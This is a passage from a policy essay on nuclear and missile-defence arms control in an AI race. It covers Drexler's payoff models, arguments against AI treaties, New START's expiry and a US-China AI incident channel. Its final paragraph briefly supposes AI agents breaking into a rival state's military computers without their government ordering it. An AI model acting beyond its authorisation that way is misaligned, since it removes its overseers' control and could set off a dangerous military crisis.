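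Drexler argues that this does not require a technology that makes defence naturally cheaper than offence. A state can afford a bad cost-exchange ratio if it builds far more defence than its rival builds offence. Suppose a treaty limits each side to 1,000 single-warhead missiles. Four interceptors per missile would cost $280 billion at present prices, or $28 billion if AI cut prices to a tenth. Without the limit, the rival could build more missiles.

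Large shields, like Golden Dome, could make a first strike safer for the attacker. If all 1,000 missiles arrived, the 4,000 interceptors would stop all but about 41. If a surprise attack had already destroyed 900 of the missiles, the attacker could fire 40 interceptors at each of the remaining 100 and would probably stop them all. States should therefore protect their weapons and command links before their cities, and build any city defences in small, equal steps. Early detection of disease could come first, because it doesn't help anyone disarm a nuclear rival.

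Verification would also be easier for some defenses than for others. Inspectors can recognize a shelter, but an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can also hit a satellite, so inspecting it would not show which use is intended. Drexler relies on "structured transparency", in which states reveal agreed facts about a system but not its design. Nobody has tried this on weapons made as quickly and in such large numbers as he expects.

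In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives each state 95 points if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, each gets either 100 or −100, so at even odds they average zero, far less than from cooperating. But a state that trusts its rival to cooperate could gain 5 points by cheating, so trust alone isn't enough. If detection led both to race, a chance of being caught above 5 per cent would remove the incentive to cheat. The threshold is this low only because Drexler assumes that domination is worth very little more than cooperation, and he admits that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

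### What a leading state would gain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States would lose by signing an AI arms control agreement. They expect China to cheat while using the agreement to slow down the United States, the current leader, whose courts would make American companies comply. They also think verification is hopeless, because the same model can draft a legal brief and help with protein design. They favor denying China chips and manufacturing tools instead.

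This is a strong argument against treaties that limit how states use AI. It is weaker against a ban on interceptors in orbit or a limit on silos, because a state can check the other side's compliance itself and resume building if the other side cheats. Soviet cheating is also more mixed evidence than they suggest, since American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was finished.

The value a leader places on domination affects how sure of winning it must be before it refuses to sign. The table varies that value, keeps Drexler's other values, and assumes that the agreement holds.

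| Value of domination | Leader should sign if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5% |
| 150 | 78% |
| 300 | 49% |

Uncertainty about who will win is therefore a good reason for a government to sign an agreement, unless it values domination much more than security. The reason is stronger early in the race, while either side might still win. Drexler thinks the uncertainty will last, but his plan involves waiting until late in the race, and by then one side may be confident of winning.

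A rival that expects to lose everything may attack before the leader is ready. The leader might promise not to use its new power, but nothing would force it to keep the promise, which Cotton-Barratt calls a commitment problem. Suppose domination is worth 300 points to the leader, and an 80 per cent chance of winning makes racing worth 220. If the leader would lose 2,000 points in a nuclear war, the agreement is better than racing when the chance of war is above about 6 per cent. Limits on interceptors and tracking satellites make the leader's promise easier to believe, because the leader would need years to rebuild what it had given up.

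In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. If he is right, the leader would also give up almost nothing by promising not to seek them. CBO estimates that dropping Golden Dome's space layer would save $743 billion over 20 years. A government that thought it could soon disarm its rival would find those savings much less persuasive. The War on the Rocks article similarly argues that some arms control depends on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, and that they may not accept this in an AI race for a lasting monopoly.

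The history of the ABM Treaty suggests that a country with a military advantage will sign an agreement limiting it when its legislature won't fund the advantage and its rival can cheaply offset it. Both conditions might now hold for orbiting interceptors, but a large lead in AI could remove both conditions.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump preferred to negotiate a new and better treaty.

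Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly without building new warheads. According to SIPRI, the United States has about 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia about 2,600, and they could load many of these onto existing missiles. New START's expiry also ended its ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to check the other's compliance. The ban is worth restoring even without limits on weapons, because a state that loses its satellites in a crisis may fear that an attack has begun.

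The United States could offer a larger bargain, giving up interceptors in orbit in return for limits on warheads. Russia and China jointly criticised Golden Dome in May 2025, and the United States wants limits on China's growing arsenal. China has so far refused to join such talks while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Talks on AI have moved a little further. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set no limits on AI or on weapons, but an incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if AI agents running in one country broke into the other's military computers, the first country's government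 could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. The two governments could later use the channel to announce interceptor tests and launches of large groups of satellites, and each could partly check the other's announcements for itself.
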